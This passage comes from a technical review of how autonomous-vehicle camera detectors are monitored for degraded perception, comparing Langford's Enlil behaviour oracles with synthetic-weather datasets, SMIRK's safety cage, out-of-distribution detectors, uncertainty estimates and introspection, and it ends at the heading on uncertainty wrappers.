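Enlil's advantage over random sampling is largest when one category is very rare. For lens flare on Waymo, random sampling would need about 17 times as many contexts as Enlil, but for raindrops on KITTI it would need less than twice as many.

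Langford estimated the totals for random sampling, such as the 24,233 random flares, from the split in a smaller sample. These projections are close to what the rounded ratios imply for most conditions, but not for KITTI fog. At an archive size of 600, the ratio of 25:1:7 implies about 6,600 samples rather than the projected 4,500, and at 1,200, the ratio of 19:1:6 implies about 10,400 rather than 15,285. Langford averaged the results over several runs, which may explain the mismatch. Random sampling would be much less efficient for fog on any of these figures, but exactly how much less is uncertain.

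Langford reports that generating contexts on a single workstation took about an hour longer per trial with Enlil than with random sampling. The comparison is presumably with ordinary, unbalanced random archives, since the large random samples were only projected. Balancing the categories by random sampling would add the time for thousands of extra evaluations. If each evaluation used all 1,108 KITTI validation images, 910 fog contexts would require about a million detector runs and 4,500 would require about five million. Enlil's extra hour is spent during development, so it does not slow the vehicle down.

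Random sampling is also a weak baseline for a condition as simple as fog. A regular grid of 30 densities and 30 intensities would take 900 evaluations, about as many as Enlil used for its archive of 600. The grid would not contain equal numbers from each category, but it would show roughly where the category boundaries lie, and the developer could then sample more densely around them. Grids become impractical as the number of parameters grows. Lens flare has seven parameters, and a grid with only four values of each would need 16,384 evaluations, so the case for an evolutionary search is much stronger for flare than for fog.

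Langford's comparison counts the contexts in each category but does not measure how varied they are. For lens flare on Waymo, Enlil filled 1,200 places from 1,409 candidates, so it rejected at most 209, including those in the wrong category, and cannot have selected strongly for novelty. Many of the contexts also descend from the same parents and may resemble each other more than random contexts would. A developer could check this by comparing the average distance between contexts in the two kinds of archive.

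Measurement error in pedestrian recall is another reason to check the archive. If a fog context falls into the pedestrian category by chance, Enlil keeps it and uses it to generate new ones. Rerunning the detector on fresh images with each archived context applied would show how many contexts still belong in their category.

### Generative models

Langford's method of altering photographs has a long history in driving research. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) describes Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, two datasets made by adding fog or rain to clear city images. More recent work uses generative models, driving simulators and recordings of real weather. Most of it aims to train better detectors. To train an oracle, the images also have to show correctly where a detector fails, and the bounding boxes have to be right even for objects the detector cannot find.

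Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can turn a photo of a daytime street into a convincing night scene with headlights and reflections. But because the model redraws the picture, a small, distant pedestrian may come out distorted, in a different place or missing. If the pedestrian is missing, the bounding box from the original photo would surround empty road, and Enlil would count the detector's failure to find a pedestrian there as an error.

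George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, try to prevent this. They train their model to keep matching parts of the day and night images similar in content, and use a detector to help penalise changes that distort or remove pedestrians. On a dataset of European city streets, training with the generated images lowered one pedestrian detector's miss rate from 20% to 16% and a YOLO detector's from 19% to 18%. Adding a limited number of real night images lowered the first detector's miss rate to 14%, the same as with the full set of real night images.

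These results show that the images are useful for training a detector, but they may be less suitable for finding out when one fails. Real darkness can make a pedestrian impossible to see, but this model learns to keep pedestrians recognisable. An oracle trained on its images could therefore underestimate the effect of darkness. The model also learns a general night-time appearance and has no parameter for the amount of light, so Enlil would have nothing to vary in its search.

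### Driving simulators

A simulator such as CARLA renders streets and traffic in three dimensions, has settings for the weather and tracks the position of every object. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) recorded the position of every vehicle and pedestrian during a drive in clear weather, then replayed the same drive in fog, rain and darkness. Labelling the images takes no extra work, and each clear image has a counterpart that differs only in the weather, which is close to what Enlil needs.

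Rendered streets look artificial, however. Shapiro and colleagues tried to make them more realistic with a diffusion model, but it introduced errors. For example, it often got cyclists wrong, so they blended more of the original rendering back into those parts of the image. They also trained a separate network on the simulated pairs to convert real clear-weather photographs into bad-weather ones.

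They then trained an object detector on each kind of image and tested it on ACDC, a dataset of real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness as well as clear weather. Every training set also included real clear images. The scores are average precision, in per cent:

| Bad-weather training images | Score on all conditions |
|---|---|
| Simulator images alone | 29.9 |
| Ordinary image processing | 32.5 |
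| Real photographs converted by the network trained on simulated pairs | 33.0 |
| The same, with a diffusion model added to the process | 32.2 to 32.3 |
| Real bad-weather images | 36.4 |

Ordinary image processing, the approach closest to Langford's, came within about half a point of the best synthetic method. Adding a diffusion model made the result slightly worse. The test measured how well the images trained a detector, so it does not show which method best reproduces a detector's failures. But the results give developers little reason to abandon simple transformations, which are fast and have adjustable parameters, just because newer methods produce more realistic images.

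### Recordings of real weather

Real images avoid the problems of simulation but are harder to label and compare. ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with clear images of the same places. The vehicles and pedestrians are different on each visit, so a drop in recall may be due to the traffic as well as the weather. Shapiro and colleagues consider exact matches practically impossible to obtain with real sensors. A developer could average over many pairs to estimate the general effect of fog, but would find it harder to label a particular density.

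Existing datasets also have gaps. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) notes that relatively few of the 100,000 labelled driving images in BDD100K show fog. The ACDC dataset had no boxes for traffic lights and signs, so the researchers derived them from maps that assign each pixel to a type of object. If two signs touch in a map, this method may draw one box around both, which would change the number of objects used to calculate recall.

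*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a more systematic set of recordings. A research car with five cameras drove on a campus, a highway, residential streets and rural roads. On each type of route, the team recorded fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. An extra set in good light on the campus brings the total to 25 scenarios. A developer could use these recordings to see whether fog affects a detector differently on a highway and in a residential street. But the weather determines the fog's density, so nobody can produce 200 more examples from a narrow band on demand, as Enlil does.

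To reduce labelling work, the same project uses a foundation model (a large model trained on very broad data) to help draw boxes automatically. This could introduce errors into an oracle's training data. If fog causes both the foundation model and the detector to miss a pedestrian, the pedestrian gets no box, and the detector's measured recall is higher than its true recall. People would need to check the labels for images taken in the worst conditions, perhaps using lidar or neighbouring video frames in which the pedestrian is easier to see.

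## Training the oracle and its reported accuracy

Once Enlil has an archive of contexts for each behaviour category, it trains the oracle, itself a neural network, on those archives. Langford and Cheng first published the method in *Know What You Know* (2021), and Langford's dissertation describes the network's design and its accuracy in each category.

### The four parts of the network

An image passes through four parts in order:

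1. The interference isolation part separates the fog, flare or rain from the street behind it.
2. The feature extraction part condenses the isolated interference into a list of numbers. For camera images, Langford uses a ResNet, a common image-processing network in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers.
3. The context regression part turns those numbers into an estimate of the condition's parameters. It has one output per parameter, so two for fog and seven for lens flare.
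4. The behaviour classification part takes the estimated parameters and gives each category a probability. If the probabilities were 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, the oracle would predict the second category.

The last two parts are small, with two layers each. The classifier receives only the estimated parameters, which for fog are density and intensity. Two images with the same estimates therefore always get the same prediction, whether the street is empty or crowded. This suits Enlil's labels, which describe contexts rather than individual images. It also means that the oracle can represent conditions only through the parameters in its specification, so it would treat smoke, for example, as fog of some density and intensity.

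### Two training stages

Each training example consists of an altered image, the parameters that produced it, and the category that Enlil found by running the detector. Enlil makes the images as it trains. In every pass through the archive, it applies each context to a clear photograph picked at random. The same fog therefore appears over many streets, so the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

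In the first stage, Enlil trains only the classifier, adjusting its weights to reduce the categorical cross-entropy. For one example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct category, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The classifier presumably learns from the true parameters, since Enlil has not yet trained the parts that estimate them.

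Enlil then freezes the classifier, so that its weights no longer change, and trains the rest of the network to estimate the parameters. The loss is now the mean squared error:

loss = [(e₁ − g₁)² + (e₂ − g₂)² + … + (eₙ − gₙ)²] / n

Here g₁ to gₙ are the true parameters of the context and e₁ to eₙ are the network's estimates.

Langford separates the stages to keep the category from influencing which features the network extracts. If all four parts of Enlil were trained on the category at once, the intermediate values could be anything that helped to separate the categories, and the output labelled "density" might have little to do with density. Langford instead trains the classifier first, then trains the other parts with a loss that depends only on the estimates. Those parts therefore have to learn what the fog looks like, and errors in the category never change how the network processes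 the image. Freezing the classifier in the second stage may make no difference, because the network computes the estimates before it reaches the classifier, so the second loss could not alter the classifier's weights anyway.

A drawback of this design is that mean squared error penalises a given error in density equally at every density, although some errors matter much more than others. Suppose that fog starts to harm detection at a density of 0.40. An estimate of 0.43 when the true density is 0.38 raises a false alarm, while an estimate of 0.85 when the true density is 0.80 leaves the category unchanged. Training on the category as well would push the network to be most precise near the boundary, but its estimates might then no longer describe the fog accurately.

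The first part of the network is meant to isolate the interference, but the loss does not measure this directly either. Langford describes no separate target for the isolated interference, so the only evidence that this part works is the quality of the final estimates.

### What the estimated context adds

An engineer can learn from a bare category such as "compromised" that the detector is unreliable, but not why. The estimated context describes what the oracle has found in the image, such as a raindrop with a certain radius in the upper left corner.

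When debugging, a developer knows the true parameters of every simulated image and can therefore trace a wrong prediction to one of two causes. Either the network misjudged the fog, or it judged the fog correctly and the classifier put it in the wrong category. The developer can fix the first problem with more or better images, and the second with more contexts near the boundary between categories. For fog, a developer can also plot the classifier's prediction for every combination of density and intensity and look for oddities, such as a small region of "successful detection" surrounded by thick-fog combinations.

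The estimate could also reduce the work of replacing the detector. Fog looks the same whichever detector the vehicle uses, so the parts that estimate its density should remain usable. The developer would have to run the new detector on the archived contexts, relabel them and retrain the small classifier. Langford does not test this. Enlil would probably also have to search for some new contexts, because it selected the old ones to fill the old detector's categories.

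### The experiment on KITTI and Waymo

Langford built the two detectors with RetinaNet, a design that searches for objects at several image scales at once. On unaltered images, their recall was:

| Dataset | All objects | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88% | 94% | 70% |
| Waymo | 95% | 95% | 91% |

For each dataset and condition, Langford trained one set of oracles on Enlil's balanced archives and another on random archives of the same sizes. Langford then tested them all on separate images altered with random contexts and averaged the results over several runs.

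The tables give the results for the largest archives, which contain 1,200 contexts. Each category's figure is the percentage of test cases truly in that category that the oracle identified correctly, and the mean is the unweighted average of the three figures.

**KITTI**

| Condition | Training contexts | Object misdetection | Pedestrian misdetection | Successful detection | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
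| Fog | Enlil | 98.5 | 90.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| | Random | 96.9 | 0.0 | 93.2 | 63.4 |
| Lens flare | Enlil | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 81.6 |
| | Random | 75.0 | 40.2 | 94.8 | 70.0 |
| Raindrop | Enlil | 89.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| | Random | 93.2 | 60.1 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Rainfall | Enlil | 89.7 | 73.3 | 27.3 | 63.4 |
| | Random | 96.6 | 4.7 | 71.5 | 57.6 |

**Waymo**

| Condition | Training contexts | Object misdetection | Pedestrian misdetection | Successful detection | Mean |
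|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Enlil | 97.8 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| | Random | 98.0 | 88.2 | 53.3 | 79.8 |
| Lens flare | Enlil | 80.4 | 40.3 | 80.3 | 67.0 |
| | Random | 51.2 | 3.8 | 99.2 | 51.4 |
| Raindrop | Enlil | 77.0 | 52.8 | 88.4 | 72.8 |
| | Random | 56.1 | 37.1 | 96.7 | 63.3 |
| Rainfall | Enlil | 82.1 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 59.6 |
| | Random | 97.7 | 12.7 | 37.9 | 49.4 |

Enlil's oracles have the higher mean in all eight comparisons. The largest difference is for fog on KITTI, where the randomly trained oracle identified no cases of pedestrian misdetection. Its 1,200 training contexts included only about 46 examples of that category, while those of Enlil's oracle included 400. On Waymo, where random sampling supplied about 267 examples of misdetection in fog, the randomly trained oracle identified 88.2% of such cases, slightly more than Enlil's oracle did. It was weaker at identifying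 successful detection, for which it had only about 133 examples.

Balanced archives also let the oracle learn from fewer contexts. In seven of the eight combinations of dataset and condition, an oracle trained on 300 Enlil contexts had a higher mean than one trained on 1,200 random contexts. The exception was raindrops on Waymo. An oracle trained on only 300 random contexts for that condition predicted successful detection almost every time and identified none of the harmful raindrops.

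Despite Enlil's advantage, the randomly trained oracle was better at recognising harmless conditions in six of the eight comparisons. The KITTI fog oracle shows this trade-off as its archive grows from 300 to 600 Enlil contexts. Its accuracy on pedestrian misdetection rises from 34.2% to 89.0%, but its accuracy on successful detection falls from 87.3% to 73.5%. Pedestrian misdetection occurs in a narrow range between harmless and seriously harmful fog, and the oracle seems to catch more of it partly by misclassifying some harmless fog as causing it.

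The comparison also omits two simple methods that developers often use for scarce categories: showing the rare examples more often during training, or giving them more weight in the loss. Langford compares Enlil only with unadjusted random archives, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from balance and how much from the variety that novelty search is meant to provide. Reweighting could help with 46 examples of a category, but it would probably help less for lens flare on Waymo, where a random archive of 300 contained only about five cases of object misdetection.

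### Why the rainfall oracles fail

The clearest failure is on rainfall, where Enlil's KITTI oracle recognised only 27.3% of harmless cases and flagged the rest as harmful. Increasing the number of contexts from 300 to 1,200 raised the mean only from 63.1% to 63.4%. A shortage of examples does not explain the rainfall result, because the randomly trained oracle recognised 71.5% of harmless rain with only about 57 examples of it, compared with 400 for Enlil's.

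The figures suggest that Enlil's oracle could barely distinguish harmless rain from rain that impairs only pedestrian detection. It predicted pedestrian misdetection for 73.3% of the cases where that was correct, and for up to 72.7% of the harmless cases if most of its errors there were of this kind. Langford does not break the errors down, so some may have been predictions of object misdetection.

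One possible cause is measurement error around the 1% threshold for pedestrian recall, since no network could learn to predict labels that depend on chance.

The rainfall specification may add to the problem. One of its four parameters is a random seed between 0 and 100, which determines where the simulated streaks fall. Seeds 41 and 42 can produce completely different patterns, so the network has no gradual change in appearance to learn. If the network has one output for every parameter, as Langford describes, it must also estimate the seed. Without rescaling, the seed would dominate the training loss, because always predicting 50 gives a mean squared error of about 833 for the seed, while always predicting 0.5 gives about 0.08 for density. Langford does not say how the training handles this. A developer could avoid this by leaving the seed out of the regression, since the angle, density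 and intensity already describe the rain.

### What the mean can and cannot show

An unweighted mean counts each category equally, however common it is in the test. An oracle that always predicts the most common category can score well on the plain percentage of correct predictions, but with three categories its unweighted mean is only 33.3%. The next table reweights Langford's results by the approximate share of each category in the random samples.

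| Condition | Measure | Enlil oracle | Random oracle | Always predicting the commonest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | Unweighted mean | 88.3 | 63.4 | 33.3 |
| | Weighted by share | 93.1 | 92.3 | 73.1 |
| KITTI, rainfall | Unweighted mean | 63.4 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| | Weighted by share | 85.9 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Waymo, lens flare | Unweighted mean | 67.0 | 51.4 | 33.3 |
| | Weighted by share | 74.9 | 85.5 | 84.7 |

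For KITTI rainfall and Waymo lens flare, weighting reverses the ranking and puts the randomly trained oracle ahead, although that oracle is hardly better than giving the same answer every time. It scored 85.5% for lens flare even though it identified fewer than 4% of the flares that cause pedestrian misdetection.

The unweighted mean can also hide failures. Enlil's oracle for KITTI rainfall and the random oracle for KITTI fog both have a mean of 63.4%. The rainfall oracle would make a vehicle slow down in most cases of harmless rain, while the fog oracle never identified fog in which the detector misses pedestrians but still finds most other objects. A developer choosing between them would need the figures for each category.

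Neither measure gives the error rate on a real road, which depends on how often each kind of weather occurs there and how closely the simulated weather resembles real weather.

### Dangerous errors and costly errors

With three categories, the oracle can make six kinds of error, and they differ in their consequences:

| True effect on the detector | Predicts object misdetection | Predicts pedestrian misdetection | Predicts successful detection |
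|---|---|---|---|
| Object misdetection | Correct | Alarm, but the response may be too mild | No alarm: dangerous |
| Pedestrian misdetection | Alarm, perhaps with the wrong response | Correct | No alarm: dangerous |
| Successful detection | False alarm: costly | False alarm: costly | Correct |

Confusing the two kinds of misdetection matters little if the vehicle stops in both cases. A false alarm mostly causes delay, although a sudden stop in fast traffic is risky.

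Langford's tables give the exact rate of false alarms, because every wrong prediction about a harmless condition is a false alarm. For Enlil's KITTI fog oracle, the rate is 23.6%. The tables give only an upper limit for dangerous errors, in which the oracle raises no alarm in a harmful condition. The same oracle misjudged 9.9% of the fogs that cause pedestrian misdetection, but it may have predicted object misdetection for some of those and so raised an alarm anyway. For the same reason, even the random oracle's 0.0% accuracy on such fog does not prove that it gave no warning. On Waymo, the upper limits for Enlil's oracles are much higher, at 47.2% of these cases for raindrops and 59.7% for lens flare. A full table of predictions against true categories would show how many dangerous errors each oracle made.

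The classifier produces probabilities, so a developer can also trade missed failures against false alarms. Suppose it assigns 0.10 to object misdetection, 0.35 to pedestrian misdetection and 0.55 to successful detection. Successful detection is the most probable category, but the probability of a failure is 0.45. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the vehicle should treat this image as a warning. The probabilities need checking before anyone relies on them this way. If the classifier learned from exact parameters, its probabilities do not account for the uncertainty in the estimates it receives on the road.

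### The rover oracles and later work

The oracle for the construction-site rover in MoDALAS covers rainfall, dust clouds and lens flare at once. Langford describes a dust cloud by its density and intensity, as with fog. The dissertation illustrates the oracle with a light cloud that has little impact on the detector, a medium one that degrades it and a heavy one that compromises it. It gives no accuracy figure for the oracle.

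For the small rover in Anunnaki, Langford trained one oracle for lighting and another for raindrops on the lens. The lighting oracle was 83% accurate and the raindrop oracle 87%. Each oracle also receives images affected by conditions it was not trained on. For example, a large raindrop darkens part of the picture, and the lighting oracle might classify this as dim light. A developer who runs several oracles should therefore test each one on the others' conditions.

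Langford does not break the two percentages down by category, which makes them hard to interpret. If this detector's F-score of 2% under random lighting changes is an average over contexts, at most two or three contexts in 100 can have been outside the "compromised" category. An oracle that always predicted "compromised" would then be right about 97% of the time on a random sample, well above the reported 83%. The same calculation for raindrops, where the F-score fell to 5%, gives about 94%, compared with the reported 87%. Langford therefore probably tested the oracles on a more even mixture, such as contexts from Enlil's search. If the three categories were equally common, both results would be far better than guessing, but they could still hide low accuracy in one category, as the KITTI means do.

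Cheng's group has since worked more on how people behave in traffic. Michigan State University's list of the group's publications includes SafeDriveRL (2024), which combines game theory with reinforcement learning to explore how human behaviour creates uncertainty for autonomous vehicles, and SavviDriver (2025), which tests such vehicles in traffic with many participants. The latest entry on oracles in the list is the 2024 article on Anunnaki. The physical environment remains part of the research programme. In a talk that November, *Multidisciplinary Model-Based Approaches to Assurance for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng (2025) put it first among three types of uncertainty that most affect assurance.

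## Other ways to detect degraded perception

A behaviour oracle recognises only conditions that a developer has specified and simulated, and it must be at least partly rebuilt for each new detector. Other monitors avoid one or both of these limits but have other drawbacks. They differ mainly in their inputs and in what a developer must supply to train them.

| Monitor | Input | Output | Training needs |
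|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour oracle | Camera image | Behaviour category and estimated condition | A simulation of each condition and many detector runs |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Camera image, or features computed from it | Score for how unfamiliar the image is | The detector's ordinary training images |
| Detector's own uncertainty | The detector's scores, or the outputs of several detectors | Score for each box or image | None for plain confidence; several detectors for an ensemble |
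| Introspection | The detector's internal features | Score for how likely it is that the detector has failed on this image | Labelled images that the detector has not trained on |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Measured factors such as rain or darkness | Estimated error rate with an upper limit | Labelled examples in realistic proportions |
| Weather or blockage classifier | Camera image or a rain sensor | Name of the condition | Images labelled by condition |
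| Vision-language model | Camera image and a question | Answer in words | None specific to the detector |
| Cross-check | Detections from the camera and another sensor | Rate of disagreement | Little, but the sensors must be aligned |

### The safety cage in SMIRK

SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians, has an out-of-distribution detector, which its developers call a safety cage. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents the full evidence and reasoning for its safety. SMIRK drives only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h.

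SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK runs a YOLOv5 detector on the latest camera image. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the safety cage checks the image, and SMIRK brakes only if the image passes.

The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. SMIRK's autoencoder shrinks the image by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. It learns to preserve what its training images have in common, so it usually rebuilds familiar images more accurately than strange ones. SMIRK rejects an image if the mean squared error between the original and rebuilt pixel values exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 6% of the full brightness range. The check is off for objects within 10 metres, where Borg and colleagues found this measure unreliable, probably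 because few training images showed anyone so close. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

The purpose of the cage is to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something like a traffic cone. In a final test on images that the developers had not used before, it worked well for this purpose but also made SMIRK miss more people:

| | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
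|---|---|---|
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |

With the cage, both results met the project's requirements, which allowed up to 0.1 false detections per 100 images and up to 7% of pedestrians missed. The cage rejected every cube and pyramid in the test.

The cage added 2,762 misses. Of these, 2,546 were images of a construction worker, the only man in the test, and the other 216 were of a child and a woman in business clothes. Without the cage, the detector had found the worker in 99.9% of the images that Borg and colleagues scored. The cage therefore discarded thousands of correct detections, probably because nobody in the training images was dressed for construction work. Those images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes.

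In SMIRK, an alarm from the cage prevents braking, whereas a warning from a behaviour oracle would normally make a vehicle more cautious. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK this way because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that the system misses but cannot counteract sudden ghost braking. A driverless rover has nobody to brake when it misses something, so its developer should not copy this response.

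The test also contained no bad weather, so it does not show how the cage would respond to fog. Fog makes an image look different from the training images, which could raise the error. But it also removes fine detail, which makes the image easier to rebuild and could lower the error.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

Other out-of-distribution detectors compare features, the numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its answer. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the training average:

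d = √[(f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m)]

Here f is the list of features for the new image, m is their average over the training images, and S describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a single feature with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, a value of 16 gives a distance of 3. A simpler method, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each feature over the training images and flags any image with a feature outside its range.

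### Whether unfamiliar images cause failures

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions, whether or not the image resembles the training data. Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into categories such as cats and trucks. It was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. These figures don't show where the images become "out of distribution". A monitor that rejected every image at twice the brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

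Networks can also make errors on familiar images. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) makes the same point about training sets in general. It counts a monitor as good only if the monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones.

Guérin and colleagues then calculated how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch, which they could simulate because they knew which dataset each image came from. They tried 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images showed only kinds of object that the network had never learned, so every answer to them was wrong. Even in those 18, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar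 images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred or brightened copies. The figures depend on how many familiar and unfamiliar images each test contains. The networks classified whole images instead of drawing boxes around objects, but the argument applies equally to object detectors.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single predictions to a whole system's behaviour in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. Their example is a small network that balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart back and forth. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, which made the cart and pole move in ways unlike anything in training. In many settings the controller still kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of its starting point. Stronger gravity and certain pole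 lengths did cause failures, but how unfamiliar the motion was predicted poorly which settings were dangerous.

They propose predicting the safety margin instead. For the cart, this is the smallest value that either of two quantities reaches over 20 time steps:

12 − |pole angle| and 2.4 − |cart position|

A positive margin means the system stays safe. The monitor predicts the margin from the system's expected path. It also gives a range around the prediction, which it adjusts according to how often recent ranges were wrong. The monitor was tested on simulated collisions of small racing cars. However, the method assumes the obstacles' positions are known without error. If a car's camera has missed a pedestrian, the calculation leaves that pedestrian out, so this monitor cannot replace one that checks the camera.

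### The case for catching unlisted conditions

The main argument for out-of-distribution detection is that it needs no list of hazards. Smoke from a burning skip, which a behaviour oracle might mistake for fog, may make images unusual enough to detect even if no developer thought to simulate it.

An experiment with landing aircraft supports this argument but also shows its cost. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small detector to find runways in synthetic images of clear daylight. They compared three monitors:

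- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits specified for landing.
- An out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects images with extreme values compared with the training images.
- An internal-features monitor checks whether values inside the detector fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

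An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Test images | Monitor | Errors caught | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| | Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| | Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| | All three | 48% | 39% |
| Heavy artificial fog | Out-of-distribution | 96% | 94% |
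| | Internal features | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | Out-of-distribution | 16% | 22% |
| | Internal features | 16% | 18% |

The out-of-distribution monitor caught nearly all the errors in heavy fog without being given any examples of fog. But it also rejected 94% of the images that the detector got right. In effect it was detecting the fog, which raised the detector's error rate only moderately, from 20% on ordinary images to 29%. An oracle trained on this detector's response to fog could have learned how small the increase was.

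On ordinary images, the same monitor was hardly better than rejecting images at random. With medium frosted blur, it rejected good results more often than bad ones. An out-of-distribution detector can therefore also miss an unlisted condition if the condition barely changes the properties the detector measures.

Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejection of corrupted images because such images are rare, but fog may not be rare for a vehicle that works outdoors all winter. They also conclude that all three monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

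### Why confidence can stay high

A detector's own confidence is the cheapest warning signal, but it can be high when the detector is wrong. Part of the reason is how networks calculate it. A classifier that chooses between "pedestrian" and "background" gives each a raw score, a and b, and often converts them with the softmax formula:

confidence in "pedestrian" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. Raw scores of 8 and 4 give a confidence of 98%, but so do scores of 1 and −3, where the image contains much less evidence for either answer. Ordinary training also doesn't penalise high confidence on images unlike any in the training set. *The Road to Safety* (Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024), a review by engineers at Bosch, reports that networks can make confidently wrong predictions on such images.

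The review distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, for example when rain or a blocked lens hides part of the scene, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in training. An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, can estimate both. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, where entropy is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder.

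If two networks each give a 50% probability that a shape is a pedestrian, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric because each prediction is itself uncertain. If one network gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because each prediction is certain and the two disagree. The network giving 100% would not have indicated a problem on its own.

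An ensemble of five detectors needs roughly five times the computing power of one, which is hard to provide in a moving vehicle. Araújo and colleagues describe ensembles that need less computing power because the networks share most of their layers and differ only at the end. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

Better uncertainty estimates do not always help much. *Uncertainty-Aware Pedestrian Attribute Recognition via Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) trained a network to estimate how much evidence it had for each attribute of a pedestrian. The paper then discarded the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest, which was at most 0.84% higher than with ordinary softmax confidence.

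*Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) examined a detector that estimates the uncertainty of each bounding box's position. The estimated uncertainty rose with distance, obstruction and poor image quality, and was higher on average for wrong detections. It could therefore help a vehicle spot misplaced boxes but, like a confidence score, it could not reveal pedestrians the detector had drawn no box around.

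### Introspection

In introspection, a second, smaller model uses the detector's internal features to predict whether the detector's output for the current image is poor. Unlike a score attached to a box, this prediction is available even when the detector draws no boxes.

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) trained such a model to predict when the detector's mean average precision on a single image would fall below a critical threshold. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), by the same researchers, made the prediction over a sliding window of images, which suits longer-lasting conditions. Yatbaz and colleagues have developed introspection for camera detectors since 2023 and for lidar detectors since 2024.

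In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) compared several versions. They labelled an image as an error if the detector missed at least one object, because an average over classes can hide a single missed person. Their method combines features from four layers of the detector, while earlier methods used only the last. They also trained a model on the detector's confidence scores alone. The table shows how often each method ranked an image with a miss as more suspicious than an image without one. Guessing would give 50%.

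| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 73.5% | 79.3% | 84.2% |
| KITTI, DETR | 85.4% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 79.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

Confidence did much better here than in the work of Yatbaz and colleagues, who got 44% using only a lidar detector's highest score. The detectors and datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that confidence is more useful when a trained model uses all the scores together.

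Internal features clearly helped on KITTI. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting, the four-layer method beat the confidence scores by less than 2 percentage points, and the last-layer method did slightly worse than confidence. Introspection therefore helped little in the conditions where a vehicle most needs a warning.

Ranking images well also does not guarantee that a method will raise alarms accurately. For DETR on KITTI, the four-layer method ranked images best but missed 21% of the errors at its chosen threshold, compared with 6% for the last-layer method. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the four-layer method missed only 3% of the errors, but its F-score of 0.81 implies that about three in ten of its alarms were false.

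The labels limit what these monitors can learn. A missed car in the distance counts as much as a missed pedestrian in front of the vehicle. Crowded images are also more likely to contain at least one miss, so a monitor could score well partly by recognising crowds. An oracle's labels avoid the crowding problem, but introspection can also respond to failures unrelated to the weather.

Introspection needs little compute. Keser and Knoll's model has 1.8 million parameters and processes an image in less than a millisecond. But introspection requires access to the detector's internal features, which a company that buys a sealed camera system may not have.

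### Uncertainty wrappers

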